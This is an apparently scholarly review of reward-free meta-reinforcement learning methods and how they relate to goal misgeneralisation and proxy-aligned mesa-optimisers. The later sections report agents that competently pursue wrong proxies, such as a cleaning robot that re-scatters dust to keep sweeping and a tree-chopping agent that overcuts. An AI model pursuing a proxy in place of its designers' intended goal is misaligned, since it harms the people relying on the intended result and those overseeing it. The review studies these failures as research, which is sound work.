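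The values of $A_\psi$ can also mislead someone who reads them as judgments of individual actions. For example, a robot might often begin by tapping a pipe, which rings in some buildings and thuds in others. Tapping gives no reward, but all the robot's actions depend on the same network weights, so an update that makes tapping more probable may also make the robot turn left at the next corridor. If the exit is on the left in every building with ringing pipes, the outer loop may learn to give a high value to a tap that rings. An engineer who saw that value might conclude that the robot prefers ringing pipes, when the value only serves to steer it to the exit.

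### What NoRML's experiments tested

In the simplest of the paper's three problems, the agent is a point that must move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ on a plane. Each task rotates all of the agent's actions by an unknown angle. With a 90-degree rotation, an action to the right moves the agent up, and a downward action moves it right. The agent sees its own position, so its exploratory moves reveal the rotation.

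Yang and colleagues plotted the learned function for actions of length 1 taken from the starting point, in a task without rotation. It had a smooth peak at the action that leads straight to the goal. To work in the rotated tasks too, the function presumably scores a move by where the point ends up. In the 90-degree example, a downward action that carried the point to the right would get a high score, and the gradient step would make downward actions more probable without the agent having to work out the angle.

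With a shaped reward equal to the negative distance to the goal at each of ten steps, the total return rose to about −0.4 when the method included the offset. Without the offset, neither NoRML nor MAML got above −1. The plotted trajectories show that the offset helps by making the exploring policy's widely scattered moves less variable, even before any gradient step.

A second version had a sparse reward of −1 per step, and the episode ended when the point came within 0.1 of the goal or after 100 steps. MAML's performance fell sharply on this version. All rollouts that miss the goal have the same return of −100, so MAML's inner step has little to distinguish a near miss from a walk in the wrong direction. NoRML learned a function of nearly the same shape as before. Its inner step doesn't use reward, and the outer loop can build up the function from successes across many tasks.

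In cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the angle sensor is off by up to 10 degrees in either direction. The transitions reveal the error, because if the sensor reads 5 degrees but the pole shows no tendency to fall, the pole must be close to upright. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. Both NoRML and MAML eventually reached 500, and NoRML needed less training, even though MAML also had rewards in its inner loop. Domain randomisation, which trains one policy on all the variations and does not adapt it afterwards, could not solve the task, so some form of adaptation was necessary.

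In the last problem, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah may have the torques of its two hip joints swapped. Yang and colleagues also removed the runner's position and forward speed from its observations, to imitate a robot without a tracking system. NoRML learned faster than MAML and reached a higher return. It adapted reasonably well after a single rollout, whereas MAML, which has to estimate advantages from noisy returns, needed at least five for a similar result.

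This last result is weaker evidence of generalisation because there are only two tasks, swapped and not swapped. The agent has met both in training and only has to recognise which one it faces. Domain randomisation also reached a similar final return without any adaptation, although the runner's body swung more.

The signal that replaces reward differs between the problems. The point agent can observe its progress directly because its reward depends only on its position. The cartpole agent can tell from the pole's motion whether it is likely to fall. The half-cheetah is the clearest case of a reward correlate. The distance it covers determines its reward, but it can't observe that distance, so its learned function has to rely on limb posture and movement, which correlated with forward speed in training.

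Yang and colleagues report no test in which these signals mislead. In all three problems, the test tasks come from the same range as the training tasks, and for the point agent that range already contains every possible rotation. If the goal moved to $(-1,0)$, the learned function should still favour moves to the right, so the agent would compensate for the rotation and travel efficiently to the old goal. MAML might correct this mistake, because it would receive low rewards there. For the half-cheetah, a similar test would be a slippery floor on which the legs run properly but the body hardly advances.

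### Practising in a learned model of the new task

Ada and Ugur need only one real attempt at the new task because their agent generates the other 24 rollouts itself. They first train NoRML in the usual way and keep the transitions from its training, without the rewards or the hidden parameters of the tasks. They then use these transitions to train a conditional neural process, a network that predicts how an unfamiliar task behaves from a few examples.

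An encoder $g$ turns each observed transition into a vector, and the network averages the vectors. A decoder $f$ combines the average with a new state $s_q$ and action $a_q$, and outputs a mean and a spread for the state that follows:

$$(\mu_q,\sigma_q)=f\Big(s_q,\,a_q,\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}g(s_i,a_i,s'_i)\Big).$$

Because the examples are averaged, their order doesn't matter and the agent can supply however many it has. At meta-test, it collects one real rollout and computes the average. To generate an imaginary episode, it starts from the real initial state, samples an action from its policy, predicts the next state with the network, and repeats the last two steps until the episode ends. It then takes NoRML's gradient step on 24 such episodes and the real one together.

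The results below are returns after adaptation, with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs. The last column gives NoRML's return with 25 real rollouts, where the paper reports one.

| Task and real data | NoRML | With generated rollouts | NoRML, 25 real rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point agent, 1 rollout | −11.49 ± 1.44 | −1.02 ± 0.09 | −1.20 ± 0.12 |
| Cartpole, 5 transitions | 145 ± 49 | 424 ± 40 | – |
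| Cartpole, 50 transitions | 239 ± 56 | 427 ± 43 | – |
| Walker, 1 rollout | 1609 ± 317 | 1845 ± 339 | 1755 ± 371 |

A point agent that stayed at its starting position would score −10, so NoRML with one real rollout did worse than not moving. This is consistent with the half-cheetah result, because one rollout is enough to tell which of two wirings a robot has, but ten noisy steps give only a rough direction for the gradient when any rotation is possible. The generated rollouts remove most of that noise. In the cartpole task, five real transitions were nearly as useful as 50, which suggests that the network can infer the sensor's bias almost at once.

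The evidence from the walker, a simulated two-legged robot with unknown mass, inertia, damping and friction, is weaker because the three confidence intervals overlap heavily. Ada and Ugur trained on 40 versions of the robot and tested on 10 others from the same range. Testing more versions might show whether the difference is real.

The method changes the data that NoRML's learned function scores, but the same function still stands in for reward. If the point agent's goal moved, the generated rollouts would help the agent reach the wrong place with less real experience. The predictions can also be wrong. Ada and Ugur suggest that the generated data may help partly because it resembles what the network saw in training and is less noisy than real samples. In a truly unfamiliar task, that resemblance would be a drawback, because 24 of the 25 episodes could reflect a more familiar environment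 than the robot's actual one. The paper reports no tests with a moved goal or a truly unfamiliar task.

### Learned critics and intrinsic rewards

NoRML's function scores each transition separately. A learned critic can use the history of the task, so the same movement can get a different value once the agent has learned more about its situation.

The inner loop can use the critic's output as an advantage, or it can use a standard algorithm to maximise a learned intrinsic reward. The standard algorithm also credits each reward to the steps that led up to it, while a learned advantage affects only the action it belongs to. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* compares the two approaches on simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses a button, closes a door or reaches a point in space.

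In both versions, a recurrent network takes the interaction so far as input and gives the policy a number at each step. The researchers train this network as a reinforcement-learning agent whose actions are these numbers and whose reward is the real, shaped reward that the policy then receives. Unlike NoRML, the method does not differentiate through the inner step, so it can work with any inner algorithm, but its training signal is noisier.

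At test time, a fresh policy with random weights learns for 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. Policies trained on the learned intrinsic reward succeeded more often than those trained on the hand-designed shaped reward, and policies given only a sparse reward for success made little or no progress. Policies trained on the learned advantage did slightly better than those trained on the intrinsic reward, but the difference was statistically significant only for button pressing and for the training tasks of a broader benchmark.

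The recurrent network still receives the sparse success signal at test time, so these experiments are not fully reward-free. The network could hardly do the reaching task without this signal, because the benchmark hides the goal's position and, as with the unmarked goal on the circle, moving the arm would not reveal it. The stand-in for reward therefore combines the network's interpretation of the arm and objects with the occasional success signal.

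The broader benchmark contains something close to a test with a misleading signal. It has ten kinds of task for training and five others for testing. Training includes opening a door and closing a drawer, and testing includes closing a door and opening a drawer. If the network had learned to reward a closed drawer, its rewards would favor the wrong behavior when the task was to open one.

Success was much lower on the new kinds of task than in training, although the learned signals still improved on a random policy. The paper averages success rates over all five kinds and does not describe what the arm did when it failed. It is therefore impossible to tell from the averages whether the arm learned competently from the wrong signal, for example by pushing firmly on a drawer it should have pulled, or failed to learn and waved about in the air. A record of each drawer's final position would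 largely settle this.

### Hebbian plasticity

Some methods adapt without scoring actions. Ada and Ugur mention Rapid Motor Adaptation, a technique for walking robots. It first trains a policy that receives a compressed description of the environment, then trains a second module to estimate this description from recent states and actions. When the robot steps onto a new surface, the estimate changes and the policy responds. The policy learned from reward during training how to respond to each surface, so the robot only has to recognise which surface it is on.

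Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, go further and let all the connection weights of a simple network change continually, according to rules that do not contain reward. Hebbian plasticity is a theory of learning in the brain, in which the connection between two neurons changes with the correlation between their activities. If $o_i$ is the activity of the neuron that sends a signal and $o_j$ that of the neuron that receives it, the weight $w_{ij}$ between them changes at every time step by

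$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,(A\,o_i o_j+B\,o_i+C\,o_j+D).$$

The coefficient $A$ scales the product of the two neurons' activities, $B$ and $C$ scale the activity of each neuron alone, $D$ adds a constant drift, and $\eta$ sets the speed of change. With $\eta=0.1$, $A=1$, $B=C=0$ and $D=-0.1$, the weight rises by $0.1\times(0.64-0.1)=0.054$ if both neurons have an activity of 0.8. If one has an activity of 0.8 and the other −0.8, the weight falls by 0.074. Every connection has its own five coefficients, so the same activity can raise one weight and lower another.

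The outer loop is an evolution strategy, which searches by trial and error without computing gradients. In each generation it makes several hundred slightly altered copies of the coefficients. Every copy controls an agent for one lifetime that starts with random weights, and the total reward over that lifetime is its fitness. The search then moves the coefficients $\mathbf{h}$ towards the alterations that did well:

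$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}+\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(\mathbf{h}+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of copies, $\epsilon_i$ the random alteration of copy $i$, $\sigma$ its size and $F$ the fitness. The agent itself never has access to $F$. Since its weights start at random in each lifetime, whatever it inherits from earlier generations must come through the plasticity rules. (In the car-racing task below, the early layers that process the image are an exception and keep fixed weights.)

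In that task, the agent sees an image of a race track and has to drive round it quickly. The plastic network scored 872 on average over 100 drives, compared with 711 for a fixed-weight network optimised with the same strategy. Its score was close to the best published result at the time, 914, even though it had to organise its weights again at the start of every drive.

The second task bears more directly on adaptation. A simulated four-legged robot earns reward for the distance it walks along a fixed axis in 1,000 steps. Najarro and Risi trained with an intact robot and with one whose right front leg was damaged, and then damaged the left front leg instead. These are the average distances for the best solutions of a single evolutionary run:

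| Robot | In training | Plastic weights | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1051 ± 113 | 1604 ± 171 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1019 ± 116 | 1431 ± 54 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 ± 95 | 68 ± 56 |

The fixed network walks much better than the plastic one in the two bodies it was trained on, but hardly moves in the third, which has new damage. The plastic network still walks with the new damage, though it covers less than half its usual distance. In every run, the fixed network failed to travel the 100 units that the paper counts as walking with that damage. The plastic networks varied a great deal, and Najarro and Risi could not say why only some generalised. They suspect that reliable generalisation would require training on many random kinds of damage.

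Most of the adaptation happens early. When the researchers stopped the weight changes partway through a lifetime, 30 to 80 steps had been enough to reach weights that produced a good gait. In another test, they set a third of the weights to zero, and the network recovered a working gait within a few steps. They describe this as an attractor, a region of weight space that the network reaches from many starting points under these rules.

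The attractor makes it unclear how much the agent learns in its lifetime. The robot's network has 12,288 weights and 61,440 plasticity coefficients, so the rules could encode a nearly complete walking policy and rebuild it from random weights. The result with the left leg suggests that they do more than that, because a policy rebuilt without regard to the body would probably have failed as the fixed one did. But a test with one new form of damage is limited evidence of how much of the adaptation depends on experience.

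The weight changes depend on patterns of activity that the robot's sensors trigger in the network, and in training those patterns led to weights that let the robot walk far. No single quantity replaces reward, and the network need not represent distance, or anything else, as desirable. In this respect it resembles the agent that learns to push back against an unknown force without scoring outcomes.

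Najarro and Risi report no test with misleading sensory patterns. A damaged leg makes walking harder, but the sensor readings are still accurate, and the shorter distance reflects a loss of skill. Reversing the rewarded direction would be a more informative test. The update formula could not respond to this change, so the robot would presumably organise its weights as before and walk well in the old direction. Reversing the readings of its speed sensors instead would show how much the rules depend on them.

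### Internal rewards chosen for fitness

Animals face a similar problem on a longer timescale. Natural selection favours those that leave more offspring, but an animal learns from signals such as hunger, pain and pleasure, not from one that reports its reproductive success. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) models this computationally. An outer search chooses a reward function, an agent spends its lifetime learning from that reward, and the search scores the function by a separate measure of fitness.

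Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state the search formally. For an agent $A$, a set of possible reward functions $\mathcal{R}_A$ and a distribution $P$ over environments $E$, the best internal reward is

$$r_A^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big],$$

where $h$ is the history of a lifetime in which the agent learns from $r$, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. The set includes a reward that simply equals the gain in fitness at each step. The best internal reward can therefore never do worse on average than fitness itself, and it can do better because the agent has limited time and a limited learning algorithm.

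In the hungry-thirsty task, the agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares that barriers divide into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but these locations vary between lifetimes. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, which adds one point to its fitness. Drinking adds no points, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

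The agent receives no fitness signal and learns by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. It does observe whether it is hungry, however. Since fitness goes up exactly when the agent is not hungry, the information is available to it, and only the internal reward determines whether it treats that information as important. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives one value to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

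| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The reward function gives reward for food and a small penalty for thirst. While the agent is hungry, which is most of the time, it receives 0.04 less reward per step if it is also thirsty. All the functions that did better than the best purely fitness-based reward had a penalty of this kind, and performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04.

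The penalty helps because it shortens the delay between a useful action and its reward. An agent that gets reward only for food has to discover that a drink in one corner made it possible to eat in another some steps later. With the penalty, drinking improves its reward immediately. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average, which avoids a penalty of roughly 0.4, slightly less than the 0.5 or so that the agent gains from a meal. Every environment makes water necessary, so the outer search can build the value of water into the reward, but the water's location changes, so the agent has to learn where it is.

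A larger penalty would distort the agent's priorities. At 0.4 per step, a drink would be worth about eight meals if the value of food stayed the same. Singh and colleagues found that some of the functions they tried kept the agent free of thirst, a precondition of success, far more of the time than the best function did, but made this so rewarding that the agent ate too seldom. The outer search could reject these functions because it measured fitness in the same kind of environment.

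After the search has finished, the thirst signal stands in for part of fitness, and the paper reports no test in an environment where drinking has stopped being useful. If thirst no longer prevented eating, the published values would give the agent 1.0 for each step on which it was thirsty but fed, more than for any other condition, so with enough experience it should learn to stay by the food. This would be largely luck, because that value had little effect on fitness in the original task, where the agent was seldom fed and thirsty at once.

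Contaminated water would be a harder case. If each drink reduced the agent's fitness by more than the meals it made possible increased it, the agent would do best not to drink. But its internal reward would be unchanged, so it would keep moving between water and food. Unlike the Hebbian network, this agent receives reward throughout its life, and it can learn a new route if the water moves. But more learning would only make it better at getting the water, because the harm does not reduce its reward.

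A second task from the same line of work comes closer to separating the signal from fitness. The agent can open boxes, which in the ordinary version always contain food when closed. In another version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so the agent cannot add to its fitness during that period. The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes and learning the way between them, so it could start eating as soon as the food arrived. An agent that learned from fitness alone first had to discover that boxes were worth opening.

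Singh and colleagues explain that the search favoured this apparently pointless activity because it was useful later in every environment. The balance was again delicate, since some reward functions kept both boxes open more often but left the agent too little time to eat. If the food had never come, an agent with the best reward function would have had no reason to stop opening boxes.

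## How this relates to goal misgeneralisation and proxy objectives

An agent may keep opening boxes as skilfully as ever after the food has stopped coming. Safety researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, but their best-known experiments use agents that don't learn at test time. How far those results apply to agents that adapt without reward depends on how goal misgeneralisation is defined.

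### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes two ways an agent trained on a reward function $R$ can fail in a changed environment. It may lose its skills and get stuck, which the paper calls a failure of capability generalisation. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but appears to optimise a different reward function $R'$, so it earns little reward under $R$.

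To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a policy takes. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as a device $d$ that responds to its inputs by a fixed rule:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

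The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone has seen the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the paths it produces. Like the word "simple" in the revised version of Leike's definition, the weights stop an observer from inventing a reward function to fit any behaviour.

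Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, the negative log-probability averaged 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, a likelihood ratio of roughly eight million to one in favour of the agent explanation. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. The researchers generated these paths by rule rather than taking them from trained networks. They also concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

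The other half of the definition, low reward, is less exact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define it. This hardly matters in the two-armed bandit, because an agent that earns 0.3 per pull does worse than choosing at random. It is harder to decide whether a robot that collects half the available reward counts as having low reward.

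*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines the problem for any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. Under its definition, a model is capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it already does that task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want to pursue one.

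The two definitions differ on agents that pursue the wrong goal and could not have achieved the right one. For example, a wheeled delivery robot might learn to follow a painted line on the floor because the line led to the reception desk in every training building. In a new building, the desk is upstairs and the line leads to the boiler room. The robot travels there efficiently but earns no reward, so its behaviour meets Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because no amount of tuning would enable a wheeled robot to climb stairs.

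Reward-free agents will often meet the stricter definition. The agent that chose the wrong arm of the two-armed bandit was able to pull the right one, and a few rounds of training with reward would have taught it to do so. It lacked evidence about which outcome was worth having, which Shah and colleagues do not count as a lack of skill.

Both definitions assume that the training feedback was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates goal misgeneralisation, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training, from goal misspecification, in which someone gave it a poor proxy for the intended goal. Reward-free meta-RL can also satisfy the assumption of correct feedback, because the outer loop may score every training trial correctly.

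### CoinRun and the mazes

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

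An agent that cannot see a coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers also calculated how often a policy would collect an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, which suggests they had not entirely ignored it in training. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, a remedy the two-armed bandit example also suggested.

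Each agent had an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a state. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

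So the agent's actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same correct reward. This is a risk for methods whose inner loop learns from a critic at test time. If an engineer had used this critic to train a new policy in the changed levels, the policy would presumably have learned to stop at the wall, which neither the reward function nor the original actor favoured.

In a second environment, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent went to that corner at test time wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, up to 16 squares wide. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Much less variation had been enough in CoinRun. A likely reason is that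 an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level loses reward when the coin is in the middle, whereas a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese.

In a third environment, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. It sometimes also tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

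Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid world where apples give reward and shields protect the agent from monsters. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then continued to collect shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered the world without monsters during training, and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

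In the experiment that Leike cites as inner misalignment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so location was not a clue. They then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where the route to the gem passed through the line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time ($n=102$), so it followed colour over shape. Leike's account of the 2021 version names different objects, but the finding is the same.

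Whether this was a failure depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the agent to seek yellow things, it generalised correctly. Leike grants that it is in a way unreasonable to expect the agent to know what they wanted, but he worries that an agent that guesses wrong can still be competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

### The maze agent had no inner loop

Leike defines inner misalignment for an agent that keeps its memory across several episodes of a task and adjusts its behaviour between them. The maze agent could not do this. Langosco and colleagues based its network on a design with recurrent parts but left those parts out, and they gave it only the current frame as input. Its weights changed only during training, so seeing a hundred test mazes with a red line would not change its action probabilities in the next one.

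The experiment therefore demonstrates goal misgeneralisation in a fixed policy. We can describe it in Leike's terms by treating each maze as a single-episode task, but that leaves out the adaptation his definition was meant to capture. The experiment supports one premise of the worry about reward-free adaptation, that training with a correct reward can leave a network pursuing a correlate of that reward. It provides no evidence about whether an inner loop would make the problem better or worse.

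Memory could make goal misgeneralisation worse or help prevent it. An agent with a memory could explore the maze in its first episode and reach the yellow gem faster in each later one, so that adaptation made it better at the wrong task. But memory might also let an agent use evidence that a single image doesn't contain, such as a picture of the target shown at the start of the trial. Testing this would require an agent that has several episodes in the same maze, receives no reward input, and was trained on objects whose colour and shape always agree. If colour and shape then stopped agreeing, and the agent's route to the wrong object became shorter from one episode to the next, that would directly demonstrate what Leike describes.

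*CoinRun* (2023) comes closer to such a test. It describes an agent that trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then kept learning without reward information on levels with the coin elsewhere. It reports that this agent correctly generalised to the coin. An agent can learn from unlabelled levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which of them earns the reward. If it chooses correctly, something else in its design or training must be the reason.

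### Training history and the choice of correlate

Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred colour to shape, but this is not a general rule. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether an agent's training history predicts its choices in situations not seen in training. They trained agents to reach objects in 8-by-8 mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

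The objects had one of three colours and one of four shapes, giving 12 combinations. Brown and Young first trained one agent on each combination for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, red or black, for another 3 million steps, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first.

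Training had not required these choices to be consistent, so an agent might have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, like a chess rating, and predicted choices from the differences between scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. One score per object therefore captured most of what an agent did, even among objects it had never seen, which makes the idea of an implicit reward function more plausible than the theoretical objections alone would suggest.

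The scores also showed traces of earlier training. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal did not have them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more than they would have after the second stage alone. They also valued the new feature that accompanied it less than they would have without the shared one. Reversing the order of the two goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

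Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which all start at zero. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level, say 4, by adding half the shortfall to the value of its colour and half to the value of its shape. Training on a red cross then gives 2 to red and 2 to cross. If a black cross comes next, its shape already gives it a value of 2, so black and cross gain only 1 each.

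| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The agent in the middle row would prefer a red diamond to a black one, although its latest training rewarded it only for reaching something black. The full model also allows agents to learn to value some features faster than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 fitted parameters shared among 298 agents, some of which had also trained with a distractor object present. It predicted the agents' preferences better than the alternatives the researchers tried. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

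Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random seed and used one network design, so the preference for shape may not hold for other seeds or designs. Both stages of training used reward, which makes them a kind of outer loop, and the experiments did not test adaptation without reward. The results are still relevant to reward-free adaptation because the outer loop determines which correlates an agent will rely on later. Knowing the last set of training tasks may not be enough to predict which correlates those will be.

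### Mesa-optimisers and proxy alignment

An older account of the problem, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), concerns the algorithm inside the network. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The training process is the base optimiser. If it produces a model that is itself an optimiser, that model is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective the model uses in its search is the mesa-objective.

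By this definition, nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective, which the system actually uses, from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Langosco and colleagues' $R'$ is a behavioural objective. Langosco and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralisation can happen without mesa-optimisation, and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They add that the two might be equivalent under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimisation.

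A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not on all the data it may encounter later. In Hubinger and colleagues' discussion, the most common way this happens is proxy alignment, in which the model optimises something related to the base objective instead of the base objective itself. They illustrate two special cases of proxy alignment with a cleaning robot.

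In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy causes the intended result. A robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will leave them clean, but it will scatter the dust again if it gets the chance, so that it can keep sweeping. In instrumental alignment, achieving the intended result is a means of pursuing the proxy. A robot whose objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor unless there is an easier source, such as the soil in a potted plant.

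The terms can mislead. Langosco and colleagues describe their key-collecting agent as having an instrumental goal, because keys are a means to opening chests. In Hubinger and colleagues' scheme, the same agent, if it were an optimiser, would be side-effect aligned, because collecting keys leads to opened chests.

The same causal distinction applies to reward correlates. Pursuing a precondition for success, such as the robot chef's ingredients, corresponds to side-effect alignment, while pursuing a consequence of success, such as a user's laugh, corresponds to instrumental alignment. Colour in the maze fits neither pattern, because reaching the object caused both the contact with something yellow and the reward. Hubinger and colleagues' general definition of proxy alignment still covers cases like this, where the proxy and the reward share a cause.

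Leike's bandit with a hidden function $f$ is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues call approximate alignment, in which the model has the right objective except for errors in representing it. A neural network may approximate $f$ well on the training arms and badly elsewhere without having adopted a recognisable proxy. The distinction between approximation errors and proxies is not sharp in practice, because an approximation that happens to rely on $y$ instead of $x$ is also a proxy.

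"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that engineers could build the optimisation procedure into a system and let it learn only the objective, which would reduce the incentive for training to produce an optimiser of its own. NoRML resembles this case because its gradient step is built in and its substitute for the advantage is learned. But training data does not settle what such a function should output in unfamiliar situations, a problem the paper also notes for a learned model of the base objective.

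### Where the error sits

The CoinRun agent's tendency to go right is fixed in its weights, whatever the level looks like. A model that learns board games from written rules instead derives a new goal for each game, using a way of interpreting rules that is stored in its weights. If it misreads an unfamiliar rule, the faulty interpretation is in its weights, but the wrong goal appears only in that game.

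The difference matters for correcting the agent without retraining it. Stating the rules more clearly may be enough to correct the board-game model, whereas making the coin more conspicuous doesn't change the CoinRun agent's goal. But errors in interpretation are harder to find by testing. A tester can see within a few levels that an agent always runs to the right, while a model may interpret a thousand sets of rules correctly before it misinterprets one.

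An observer can distinguish an agent that infers its goal from one with a fixed goal by changing the evidence about the goal and holding everything else constant. If the agent's target changes accordingly, it is inferring its goal. Most agents will probably fall between the two, because the inference itself depends on fixed preferences. For example, an agent that treats the lit arm of a bandit as the best one chooses a different arm when a new task lights a different arm, but its preference for the lit arm is fixed.

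| | Goal misgeneralisation | Proxy-aligned mesa-optimiser | Pursuit of reward correlates without reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error sits | Anywhere in the learned policy | In the objective of an internal search | In the learned link between observations and reward |
| Fixed goal or inferred goal | Either; fixed in CoinRun | Either; usually discussed as fixed | Often inferred in each task, by fixed means |
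| Must the learner be an optimiser? | No | Yes | No |
| Must reward be absent at test time? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it imply bad results? | Yes, by definition | Only where proxy and base objective differ | Only where the correlate fails |

As the last row indicates, an agent can pursue a correlate of reward and still do what its designers want, for example by following a lamp that always marks the reward. If the lamp stops marking the reward and the agent still competently follows it, that is goal misgeneralisation. If the agent also searches for ways to reach the lamp, it is a proxy-aligned mesa-optimiser.

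The absence of reward affects how long an error lasts more than whether it occurs. Shah and colleagues show this with an agent that gets reward for chopping down trees and keeps learning from that reward. Trees grow back faster when more of them remain. The agent first learned to chop efficiently and cut down nearly all the trees, then got almost no reward for a long time. Because it was still learning from reward, it eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. If that learning had ended when its reward first peaked, it would have had no reward signal to correct the overcutting.

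Learning from reward cannot undo every mistake, though. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero. The agent drove the trees to extinction, and after that it could not recover, no matter what it learned.

### Whether a meta-trained network has an objective

Hubinger and colleagues thought research on RL² and similar methods was the closest machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimisers. One of their examples was a recurrent network trained by a DeepMind team that included the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. The network kept improving at new tasks after its weights had stopped changing, and the team concluded that it must be running its own learning procedure. Botvinick has said that a second learning algorithm emerges, without anyone designing it, when a network with memory is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of similar tasks. Some safety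 researchers took the result as evidence that training will often produce optimisers that nobody intended.

Others objected that the result follows from elementary theory. If an agent can't see which task it faces, the best policy depends on what has happened so far, and successful training will produce such a policy. The policy learns in the sense that its behaviour improves with experience, but this doesn't show how it works inside, and a simple heuristic might do just as well.

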